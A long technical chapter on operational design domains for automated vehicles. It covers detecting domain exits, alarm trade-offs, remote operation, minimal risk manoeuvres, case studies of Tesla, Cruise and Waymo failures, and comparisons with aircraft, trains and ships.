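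The car has to respond earlier if the location of the domain's edge is uncertain. Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 105 km/h gives its driver 10 seconds to take over and, if nobody responds, brakes gently at 2 m/s². It travels about 290 metres during the request and 210 metres while braking, or 500 metres in all. If the reported edge of a fog bank may be wrong by 100 metres, the car needs the warning at least 600 metres before that edge. If it relied on a sensor that first detects the fog at 200 metres, it would have to brake hard or enter the fog.

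Such a margin does not help with fog that nobody reports. Under the targets, a service may miss 5% of bad-weather events, compared with 2% of roadworks, where the road operator controls the work and can require its contractors to report it. The targets for the share of warnings that are correct are 92% for weather and 99% for roadworks.

### Estimating how conditions affect perception

Fog may be within the domain's limit and still make the car worse at recognising pedestrians. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this effect while the car drives. Its example is the object detector in a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians while moving.

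The engineers first map the conditions that each of the car's abilities depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the light and the angle of the sun. They then trace the causes of a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, using a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to produce it. The conditions at the ends of the branches become ODD attributes. Finally, they build a Bayesian network, which links causes to effects through probabilities, and include uncertainty about the neural network and its data. During operation, the car feeds its current measurements into the Bayesian network and gets a probability distribution for safe behaviour, with a mean and a variance.

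An example with invented numbers shows why the variance is useful. Suppose the detector recognises a pedestrian 99% of the time in clear air and 90% in fog, and the car estimates a 30% chance of fog. The mean success rate is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 96.3%, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A light mist in which the detector is known to succeed 96.3% of the time would give the same mean with no spread. A better measurement of the fog could resolve the uncertainty in the first case but would change nothing in the second.

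The paper also refines the limits of the ODD by training decision trees on simulated drives. Someone should check the resulting rules, because two of those printed conflict. With the light, sun angle and visibility in certain ranges, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it when rain is at most 1.84 (presumably centimetres an hour, the unit used elsewhere in the paper). A car at 60 km/h in light rain satisfies both, so a monitor that applied the rules as printed would place it both inside and outside the ODD. The first rule was probably meant to cover speeds only up to 56.64 km/h.

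The network's estimates also ignore any cause that nobody put in the fault tree, such as glare from wet asphalt.

### Out-of-distribution detection

An ODD monitor checks whether a condition specified in the ODD no longer holds, while out-of-distribution detection checks whether the input looks unlike the training data, without needing to identify what is wrong. The two methods can give different results. A street covered in foam from a burst fire-fighting tank may satisfy every attribute in the ODD table and still look unlike anything in the training data. Black ice is excluded from the robotaxi's ODD, but it can look like wet asphalt, which is common in the training data.

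One well-known detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points while allowing for the cloud's shape:

1. Pass the training images through the perception network and record each one as a list of numbers, z, taken from one of the network's later layers.
2. Calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together.
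3. For each new image, calculate D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
4. Raise an alarm if D² exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the network records only two numbers, one for brightness and one for contrast. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so bright images usually have high contrast. An image that scores 2 on both has a D² of 4.4. An image that scores 2 for brightness and −2 for contrast has a D² of 40, although its scores are just as far from their averages as the first image's. If the data follow a bell curve, a threshold of 9.2 would flag 1% of ordinary images. It would flag the second image but not the first. The detector can flag an unfamiliar combination of familiar values, which separate limits on each attribute would miss.

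Engineers can set a detector's false-alarm rate to 1% by choosing a threshold that 1% of held-out ordinary images exceed, provided that future driving resembles those images. They cannot set the miss rate this way because it depends on which unusual conditions the car meets. A detector that catches 99% of snow scenes in a test might catch few floods. An unusual image may also be harmless. For example, a bus with a strange advertisement could trigger an alarm even though the car has recognised the bus and is keeping its distance.

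### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if exits from the ODD are rare. Suppose the robotaxi is outside its ODD in 1 of every 10,000 minutes, and a detector catches 99% of these exits and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. In a million minutes, it will catch 99 of the 100 exits and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms will be correct.

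A robotaxi that drives ten hours a day would have about six false alarms a day and one real exit every 17 days. If it stopped for five minutes after each alarm, it would lose half an hour of service a day, and its passengers would soon stop trusting it. In a fleet of 100 cars, remote staff who spent two minutes on each alarm would spend 20 hours a day on false ones.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more exits. The next table shows counts for a million minutes, assuming that the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for minutes inside the ODD and one for exits.

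| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Exits missed, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 35 | 87% |

The right threshold depends on how bad a missed exit is compared with an unnecessary response. Moving from the first row to the second avoids about 9,000 false alarms but adds five missed exits, which is worthwhile unless a missed exit is worse than about 1,800 false alarms. It may well be worse if the exit is a flooded street and the response is to slow down for a minute. If the response is to stop in a live traffic lane, the false alarms are dangerous too. The makers could therefore use a low threshold for slowing down and a high one for stopping.

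Another option is to wait for a second alarm. If false alarms in successive minutes were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the rate from 1% to 0.01% and still catch 98% of exits that lasted long enough. But false alarms tend to cluster, because a low sun that triggers a false alarm in one minute is still there in the next. A car at 50 km/h also travels another 830 metres during the extra minute.

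Signals measured in real traffic can be much weaker than this detector. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission paper of October 2026 that tested simple warning measures on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash scored as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumption in the table, it would catch only about a quarter of crashes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Predicting crashes is a different task from detecting ODD exits, but the result suggests that makers should measure performance rather than assume 99%.

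### Remote help at the limit of the domain

A car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle might send a request for a remote operator to guide it through. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* explains what can go wrong if the connection fails while the car is still in the roadworks. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated driving system is outside the conditions it was designed for. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake as hard as it can and cause a rear-end crash.

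Operators currently decide where to use remote driving mainly by network performance. The paper argues that this is a poor basis for safety because a sufficiently reliable connection is almost impossible to guarantee. It therefore bases the domain, for both automated and remote driving, on whether the vehicle can stop safely by itself, and has a dedicated system do the stopping. Under this rule, a remote operator could guide the car through the roadworks only if the car could stop safely at any point after losing the connection.

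This means engineers have to show that the stopping system works instead of showing that the network never fails, which seems much harder. The stopping system has to work among cones and workers, where the main system cannot drive, but it only has to find a clear path for the few seconds it takes to stop. Engineers can test that on a closed course by cutting the connection.

Remote help may also be needed when the vehicle has detected everything correctly. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), written for the state's rules on driverless vehicles, points out that the police or the transport department may have to send driverless lorries off a freeway onto another route. If that route is outside a lorry's ODD, the lorry may have to go to an MRC instead, and it may block the diversion when it stops.

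The UN working group on automated driving has not settled what a car must do when the remote support it expects is missing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper for the group's October 2026 session suggests that the group might develop requirements for how a car performs in such cases. The paper distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the car keeps driving itself, from remote driving.

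### Why stopping is not always safe

Even in a minimal risk condition, the remaining risk may be unacceptable. An earlier study that shares several authors with *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The study varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking can be considered unsafe under its assumptions.

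Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h with a car 15 metres behind it. If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 12 metres, so the following driver has 27 metres in which to stop. A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 37 metres, so the cars collide. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², the driver can stop in time, but the robotaxi travels 32 metres before stopping and would hit a construction worker standing 20 metres ahead. It therefore has to know what is in front of it and behind it before it can choose how hard to brake. The paper argues that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it happens to end well.

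Where the car stops matters as much as how it brakes. It should not stop on a rail crossing or in rising water, and pulling over can itself injure someone, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, China's new mandatory standard requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. This allows the car to leave a fast lane, but it must also change lanes reliably in the conditions that took it out of its domain.

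Sometimes the safest option is to keep driving briefly outside the ODD. Suppose visibility in fog drops below the ODD's 150-metre limit when the robotaxi is 300 metres from a lay-by. At 20 km/h it would reach the lay-by in 54 seconds, whereas if it stopped in its lane it might wait 15 minutes for someone to collect it. Even if each minute of driving through the fog were ten times as dangerous as a minute stopped in the lane, driving to the lay-by would carry less risk.

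### The UN guidance on operation outside the ODD

The UN working group is preparing guidance that explains its 2026 rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the guidance for possible adoption in March 2027.

A proposal by SAE International from April 2026 is the clearest text on what a feature may do after leaving its ODD. The rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, who must be ready to take over, from those that do not. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring both types to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after an ODD exit. The proposal corrects an earlier draft, which implied that features without a fallback user could meet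 a lower standard. The correction is right because an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to move it from a bad spot. Under this wording, the robotaxi's drive to the lay-by seems acceptable as part of the stop, but continuing to the passenger's destination does not.

The guidance also treats operation outside the ODD as a reportable occurrence. GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the occurrences for which the group was preparing examples and metrics, as part of its work on monitoring vehicles in service. A later compromise, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, inserts "or" between two items in the list under operation outside the ODD, so that they read as alternatives, and replaces the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new phrase better suits a case such as a sudden cloudburst, because the car has not broken any rule when the rain exceeds its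 ODD limit. Its safety then depends on how soon it detects the change and how it responds.

Several questions remain open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of September 2026 discusses whether a feature should deactivate after an ODD exit, and gives three options for recording what happens afterwards if the feature has no fallback user. A Canadian proposal would require the system to select an MRC as well as try to reach it, and gives a lane, a shoulder and a parking spot as examples of stopping places. In July, the group postponed the case in which a car stops as planned but in a place that contributes to a collision. This gap matters for reliability because a record of successful stops could include some in dangerous places.

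Assessors may at least be able to test the stop itself. Another European Commission proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow them to run confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. They could then test the robotaxi's drive to the lay-by in visibility of 50 or 100 metres, conditions in which it should have done almost no driving in ordinary service.

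## What failures in service show about domains and competencies

When assessors test a car in thick fog, they choose the fog. In ordinary service nobody chooses what the car meets, so a failure there may involve a condition or a behaviour that every test left out. Such failures fall into four kinds:

- Use outside the ODD: someone runs the system in conditions its engineers did not design it for.
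- An unrecognised exit: the system leaves its ODD during a trip and drives on as before.
- A missing or weak competency: the system is inside its ODD and still does the wrong thing.
- An unsafe fallback: the way the system stops or hands over puts someone in danger.

To classify a failure, an investigator must know the limits of the ODD on the day it happened. California keeps a record of these limits for robotaxis. For example, in a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo attached a statement and map of the ODD that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved in November 2025.

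Much of the other evidence comes from recall reports. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and describe the remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually a software update. These reports contain facts that outsiders would struggle to obtain, such as what the car had detected, but the company writes them, so they also reflect its own view of the cause.

### Tesla Autopilot on roads with cross traffic

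On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S drove under its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was steering the car and controlling its speed. Because Autopilot is a Level 2 driver assistance system, which the driver must supervise, both the car and the driver failed.

The lorry driver should have given way, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also blamed the Tesla driver's overreliance on the automation and found that Autopilot's design had allowed it. In the 37 minutes he used the system, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. Tesla had designed the steering function for roads without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, so he was able to use it outside its ODD.

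In 2017 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that ODD limits did not apply to Level 2 because the driver decides where the system is suitable. This is hard to reconcile with J3016, which gives Level 2 features a limited ODD too. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB repeated its recommendation.

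After the Williston crash, Tesla pointed out that this was the first known death in about 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one in 94 million for all American driving. One death is too few to support the comparison, because the 95% interval runs from one death in 23 million miles to one in five billion. The comparison is also uneven, because Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways, where deaths per mile are lower than average.

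In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering function outside controlled-access highways, and suspended use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use the function outside those highways, so Tesla had strengthened supervision without narrowing the domain as the NTSB wanted.

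NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse apparently played a part. It then opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued after the update. In October 2024, it began investigating crashes of Tesla's more capable system, supervised Full Self-Driving, in sun glare, fog and dust. In these crashes, the system may have left its domain without recognising it. A year later, NHTSA began investigating reports of cars running red lights, which would indicate a weak competency. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that by November 2026 NHTSA was also investigating Tesla's Cybercab, and that it had begun one day after the vehicle's launch in Austin.

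### Cruise and the pull-over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

Cruise explained in its recall report that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. That rule is sensible after a scrape, but with a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still. The car had stopped and then moved off towards a place its software treated as safer, so this was an unsafe fallback. Cruise updated 950 cars to remain stationary after such collisions. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost its permits for both deployment and driverless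 testing.

Cruise estimated that a similar accident could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about five million miles without a human driver. At those rates, the chance of encountering the fault in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could not have relied on ordinary driving to reveal it. A track test with a dummy under the car could have exposed it in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought of that situation.

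Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Without that detail, the record described a robotaxi that braked for a pedestrian after somebody else's mistake, so an investigator would have had no reason to look at the fallback.

### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi drove into flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water then swept the empty car away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

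Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems, all those in vehicles capable of driverless operation. The report gives the share with the defect as 100%, meaning that every vehicle had the same software flaw. Waymo described the defect narrowly, saying that on higher-speed roads the car might slow but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross.

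Waymo's interim remedy changed what it calls the approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and new maps to keep vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It did not make the vehicles able to stop for floodwater. The company told FOX 7 Austin that it was working on further software safeguards. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

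A car can also be too cautious about water. In early May, a Waymo blocked a lane of North Lamar Boulevard in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses quoted by FOX 7 Austin. If the car could not judge the depth, stopping was a better mistake than driving on, but it was still a failure of reliability for anyone stuck behind it.

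### Waymo and freeway construction zones

When Waymo opened freeway service to the public in November 2025, its engineering director Pierre Kreitmann noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Within six months, construction zones had become the main difficulty. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later events from Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

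| 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix: cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again the next day |
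| 16 to 29 June | No event listed | Updated the software in 3,871 vehicles and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | Suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo attributed the spring events to some cars failing to recognise the construction zone and others giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the case of the ambulance behind the left-turning robotaxi, since a car may be able to avoid a hazard and respect a line of cones, yet prioritise wrongly when it has to do both.

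The June update improved recognition of the zones, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. But on 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to the public and the earlier incursions of 18 May. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

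Waymo named 13 events in its first recall, over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and there were 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn. Waymo had more cars by autumn, so the rate per closure may well have fallen, but it publishes no count of freeway miles or closures encountered. The two recalls may also define an incident differently. Still, the counts give little sign that the June remedy solved the problem.

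### School buses, hand signals and a power cut

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's school-bus failures began with a software release in August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo corrected this by 17 November and recalled 3,067 systems. However, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA was reviewing happened after that date, and in November 2026 the agency began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

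On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped in response to a police officer's hand signals, then lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, moved forward and hit another vehicle (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, 2026). The car could read the signal but did not keep obeying it once the officer was out of view, a failure that would not show up in a test where the officer stays visible.

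On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But it said the cars sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and those requests had piled up. Suppose the cars send 60 requests a minute and 20 staff can each answer two a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another five minutes. Each car might have handled a single dark signal, so no test of one car would reveal a failure that appeared only because hundreds needed the same help at once.

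### Narrowing the domain or adding a competency

After a failure, a company can keep its cars out of the conditions where it happened or improve how they drive in them. Narrowing the domain is much faster. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, but the software for construction zones did not start to reach them until four weeks after the May events. The hand-signal update was not complete until 6 November, six months after the crash.

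How well narrowing the domain works depends on whether the operator can tell in advance where the excluded condition will be. A map can keep every car off freeways because their locations are fixed. Waymo's interim remedy for floods relies on weather and location to predict them, but a blocked drain may flood a street that the new map still permits. The narrower domain therefore reduces how often cars need the missing competency in floods, but some car will eventually need it.

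Narrowing an operational design domain reduces the service a system can offer. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing the freeways in California could change a robotaxi's routes and the length and cost of its rides. Suspending driverless service also stops it from producing evidence about the condition that caused the trouble, though Engadget reports that Waymo may test on freeways outside California with human safety drivers.

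A new competency keeps the service running but needs evidence that it works. Under the 3/n bound, showing that the cars wrongly enter at most one closure in 1,000 takes 3,000 closures without a mistake. In June, Waymo began to resume freeway driving nine days after the first cars received the new software. The cars could hardly have met that many closures in that time, so most of the confidence must have come from simulation, closed courses and earlier recordings. A software change may also damage a behaviour that used to work, as the August 2025 release did with the cars' behaviour around school buses.

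Companies do not always accept a narrower domain. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the district while pupils were getting on and off buses, until it had completed its updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson. The district had recorded its 20th incident by 1 December, after the update.

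A pause of a few hours a day, until the update had a clean record of some weeks, would have done little harm compared with the risk to children near stopped school buses. Refusing the pause was defensible, because many of the passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars instead, and Waymo's injury rate is much lower than that of human drivers. But that rate is an average over all miles, so it is weak evidence about the few minutes around a stopped school bus, where a child may step out from behind it. In general, it seems right to narrow the domain first, then add the competency, and widen the domain again only when the evidence supports it.

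### Failures beside total exposure

All these failures are rare compared with the amount of driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week in spring 2026. At that rate, there were about 2.7 million trips over the 38 days of the first construction-zone events, or about one named event per 200,000 trips.

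Most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane, so this figure doesn't measure how well the cars handle one. If they met 2,000 closures in that period (an invented number), they failed at about one in 150. A rate per trip measures how much danger the fault adds to the whole service, but assessing whether the cars have the competency requires a rate per closure. The 13 events also happened on only three days, so they provide much less independent evidence than 13 separate failures would.

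Waymo linked 12 school-bus citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the fleet drives 2 million miles a week, which implies roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Waymo's cars have injury crashes of any kind about once in 1.5 million miles. The citations were therefore about as frequent as injury crashes, but none appears in the crash statistics because nobody was hit.

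High mileage can also count against a company. NHTSA cited Waymo's mileage and its own discussions with the company when it concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". A fault that has been filmed a few times has probably occurred more often off camera. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. That is the right comparison for judging the harm, but readers cannot make it because Waymo's report does not give the human figure.

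### When one event fits two kinds

Most of these events fit more than one of the four kinds, depending on what the ODD and the list of competencies are taken to include.

| Event | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | The driver used Autopilot outside its ODD | The car lacked the competency to brake for a crossing lorry |
| Cruise, 2023 | The car chose an unsafe fallback | The car lacked the competency to detect a person underneath it |
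| San Antonio flood, 2026 | The car left its ODD and did not respond to the exit | The car lacked the competency to stop for deep water |
| Freeway construction, 2026 | The cars did not recognise that a closed lane was outside their ODD | The cars were weak at obeying cones and closure signs |

Waymo's own flood report describes the defect as a behaviour, slowing where the car should have stopped, but the remedy it gives is a change to the domain. Under the new limits, if another car entered deep water on a road that the weather controls should have closed, an investigator would classify the failure as use outside the ODD, even if the car did exactly what the first one did.

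Who is to blame for a crash involving a driver assistance system depends largely on how the crash is interpreted. If the Williston crash was due to misuse, the driver was mostly responsible because he ignored the manual. If a car that can locate itself on a map should not have offered the function on that road, Tesla bears much of the responsibility. The NTSB took a position between the two, which seems fair, since the driver could have watched the road and Tesla could have restricted the system.

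A robotaxi company cannot shift blame to a driver. It defines the ODD, dispatches the cars and writes the software, so it is responsible however a failure is classified. The classification still affects its published record. Suppose the small-town robotaxi fails ten times in a year, six of them on flooded streets. If the company then excludes any street that might flood and recounts the year under the new ODD, it can report four failures "inside the domain". This change does not improve the car, and it makes passengers safer only if the car actually stays off those streets.

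Two rules would prevent this. An investigator should judge each event by the ODD in force on the day and record it under every kind of failure whose correction would have prevented it. The investigator would then record the San Antonio flood as both a domain failure, because the ODD included roads likely to flood, and a competency failure, because the car lacked the ability to stop. The case would stay open until Waymo had dealt with both. The French transport ministry's guidance has a similar effect because it leaves hazards out of its definition of the ODD, so if a company permits its cars on the freeway, they have to cope with the roadworks there.

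## Operational domains for aircraft, trains, ships and robots

A robotaxi that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) can usually stop, though not always in a safe place. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a ship without power may drift onto rocks. Makers of these machines therefore set and enforce operating limits in different ways, some of which are much older than the ODD concept.

| Machine | Typical limits | Who or what enforces them | Response at the edge |
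|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Speed, altitude, load, weather | The pilot and, on some airliners, computers | Returns within its limits or abandons the landing |
| Train | Line, speed, signalling | The train protection system | Brakes to a stop |
| Ship | Area, wind, waves, visibility, traffic | A human master and the flag state | Enters a fallback state, such as holding position |
| Drone | A volume of airspace | The operator and the aviation authority | Turns back or ends the flight |
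| Warehouse robot | Task, floor, load, people nearby | The site's operator | Stops |

### Aircraft

Aircraft designers have long worked with a flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude and load factor (lift divided by weight) in which an aircraft can fly safely. These limits depend on one another. The stall speed, below which the wings no longer provide enough lift, rises with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft that stalls at 100 km/h in straight flight stalls at 141 km/h in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, where the load factor is 2. The stall limit is conditional, like the robotaxi's rain rule, but engineers can derive it from physics and confirm it in flight tests.

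The flight envelope describes how an aircraft moves, not what its cameras can see. A neural network that recognises runways might fail in haze while the aircraft is flying normally. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2024) therefore uses an operational domain to describe the conditions for the whole system and a more detailed ODD to describe those for the component that contains the machine learning. EASA's ODD is narrower than the one in road transport, which covers a complete driving feature.

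One of EASA's worked examples is a visual landing system from the company Daedalean. It helps pilots of small aircraft land on hard runways, in daylight and good visibility. A neural network finds the runway in 512-by-512-pixel images from a camera on the nose. The system then shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

The main parameters of the operational domain are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds brightness and contrast, because the network receives only pixels. Two approaches in the same weather can produce quite different images if the sun is behind the aircraft in one and ahead of it in the other.

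EASA expects developers to collect data that match the ODD and to check that the data are complete and representative. Developers can check completeness by dividing each parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. Five intervals for each of the eight parameters give 390,625 boxes, some of which should be empty. For example, an aircraft 2 km from the runway on a 3-degree slope is about 105 metres above it, so no image can combine that distance and slope with a height of 500 metres. Experts therefore have to review how the parameters depend on one another to tell gaps in the data from impossible combinations.

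A large number of images can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A camera that takes ten images a second during the last two minutes of an approach produces 1,200 images, but they all show the same runway in the same weather. In the landing example, the developers split the data by runway and by landing so that the test images include some runways that were not used in training. Separate groups prepare the training and test data.

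Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, read EASA's guidance as requiring proof that the ODD has no critical gaps in coverage. Such a proof can apply only to the listed parameters, and none of the eight describes a straight road beside the airfield that looks like a runway. EASA acknowledges that assessing completeness depends heavily on expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's guidance offers only limited help in defining the two domains.

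*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) contrasts this approach, which starts from the data a component may receive, with the scenario-based approach used for road vehicles. Starting from data suits a landing system because a runway does not react to the aircraft, but it would be less suitable for the robotaxi's left turn, where the oncoming driver reacts to the car.

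At the edge of its ODD, the landing system can withhold its output or signal the pilot to abandon the landing. The pilot is still flying and can see the runway, so a failure to detect that the system has left its ODD need not cause an accident. The same failure would be much more dangerous if the system were connected to an autopilot, even with an identical ODD. EASA notes that the developers would then have to consider more severe failures.

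The 2024 guidance is not binding. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA began a three-month consultation on formal rules in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply those rules to each branch of aviation.

### Trains

Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades, largely because engineers control the surroundings. Fences and platform doors keep people off the track, and the signalling system lets a train enter a section only when no other train is in it. These controls enforce most of the limits of the operational domain, so a train has to recognise much less than a robotaxi does.

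A main line has level crossings, fallen trees and stray cattle. A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop from 160 km/h, and it cannot steer around obstacles. Even a very good obstacle detector would often detect a person too late for the train to stop, so an autonomous train still needs fences and crossing barriers.

Researchers have proposed an operational design condition for autonomous trains. The term is broader than "operational design domain" and usually covers the state of the vehicle and its staff as well as the surroundings, so worn brakes can be a limit just as fog can. A train that reaches such a limit normally stops. Stopping is safer for a train than for a car on a motorway because signals hold back the next train, but there are exceptions, such as in a tunnel filling with smoke.

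### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, it plans to collect data on how the voluntary code works.

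The code's text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), sets limits at two levels. The operational envelope sets the conditions for the whole ship, including its area of operation, the traffic, the weather, and how the crew and the systems share the work. Each autonomous or remotely operated system also has its own ODD and should be able to detect whether it is operating within that ODD. Suggested limits include wind speed, sea state, water depth and the number of other ships within six nautical miles.

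Suppose a small container ship uses cameras and radar to detect other vessels. Fog takes the cameras outside their ODD, but the ship's envelope allows it to continue on radar at a lower speed. The code calls this a degraded state. If the radar also fails, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and must enter a fallback state its designers defined in advance. Near the coast it might anchor, but in deep water it would need another fallback, such as holding its position with its engines. If it cannot maintain any fallback state, the operators activate a contingency plan.

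Separating the ship's limits from those of its systems is useful because losing one sensor need not end the voyage, but it also makes records hard to compare across fields. IMO's definition of an ODD includes internal events such as component failures, whereas SAE's includes only external conditions. A failed radar could therefore count as an ODD exit on a ship and as a system failure in a car. The code's chapter on system design also uses "fallback state" for operation at reduced performance, which the code elsewhere calls a degraded state.

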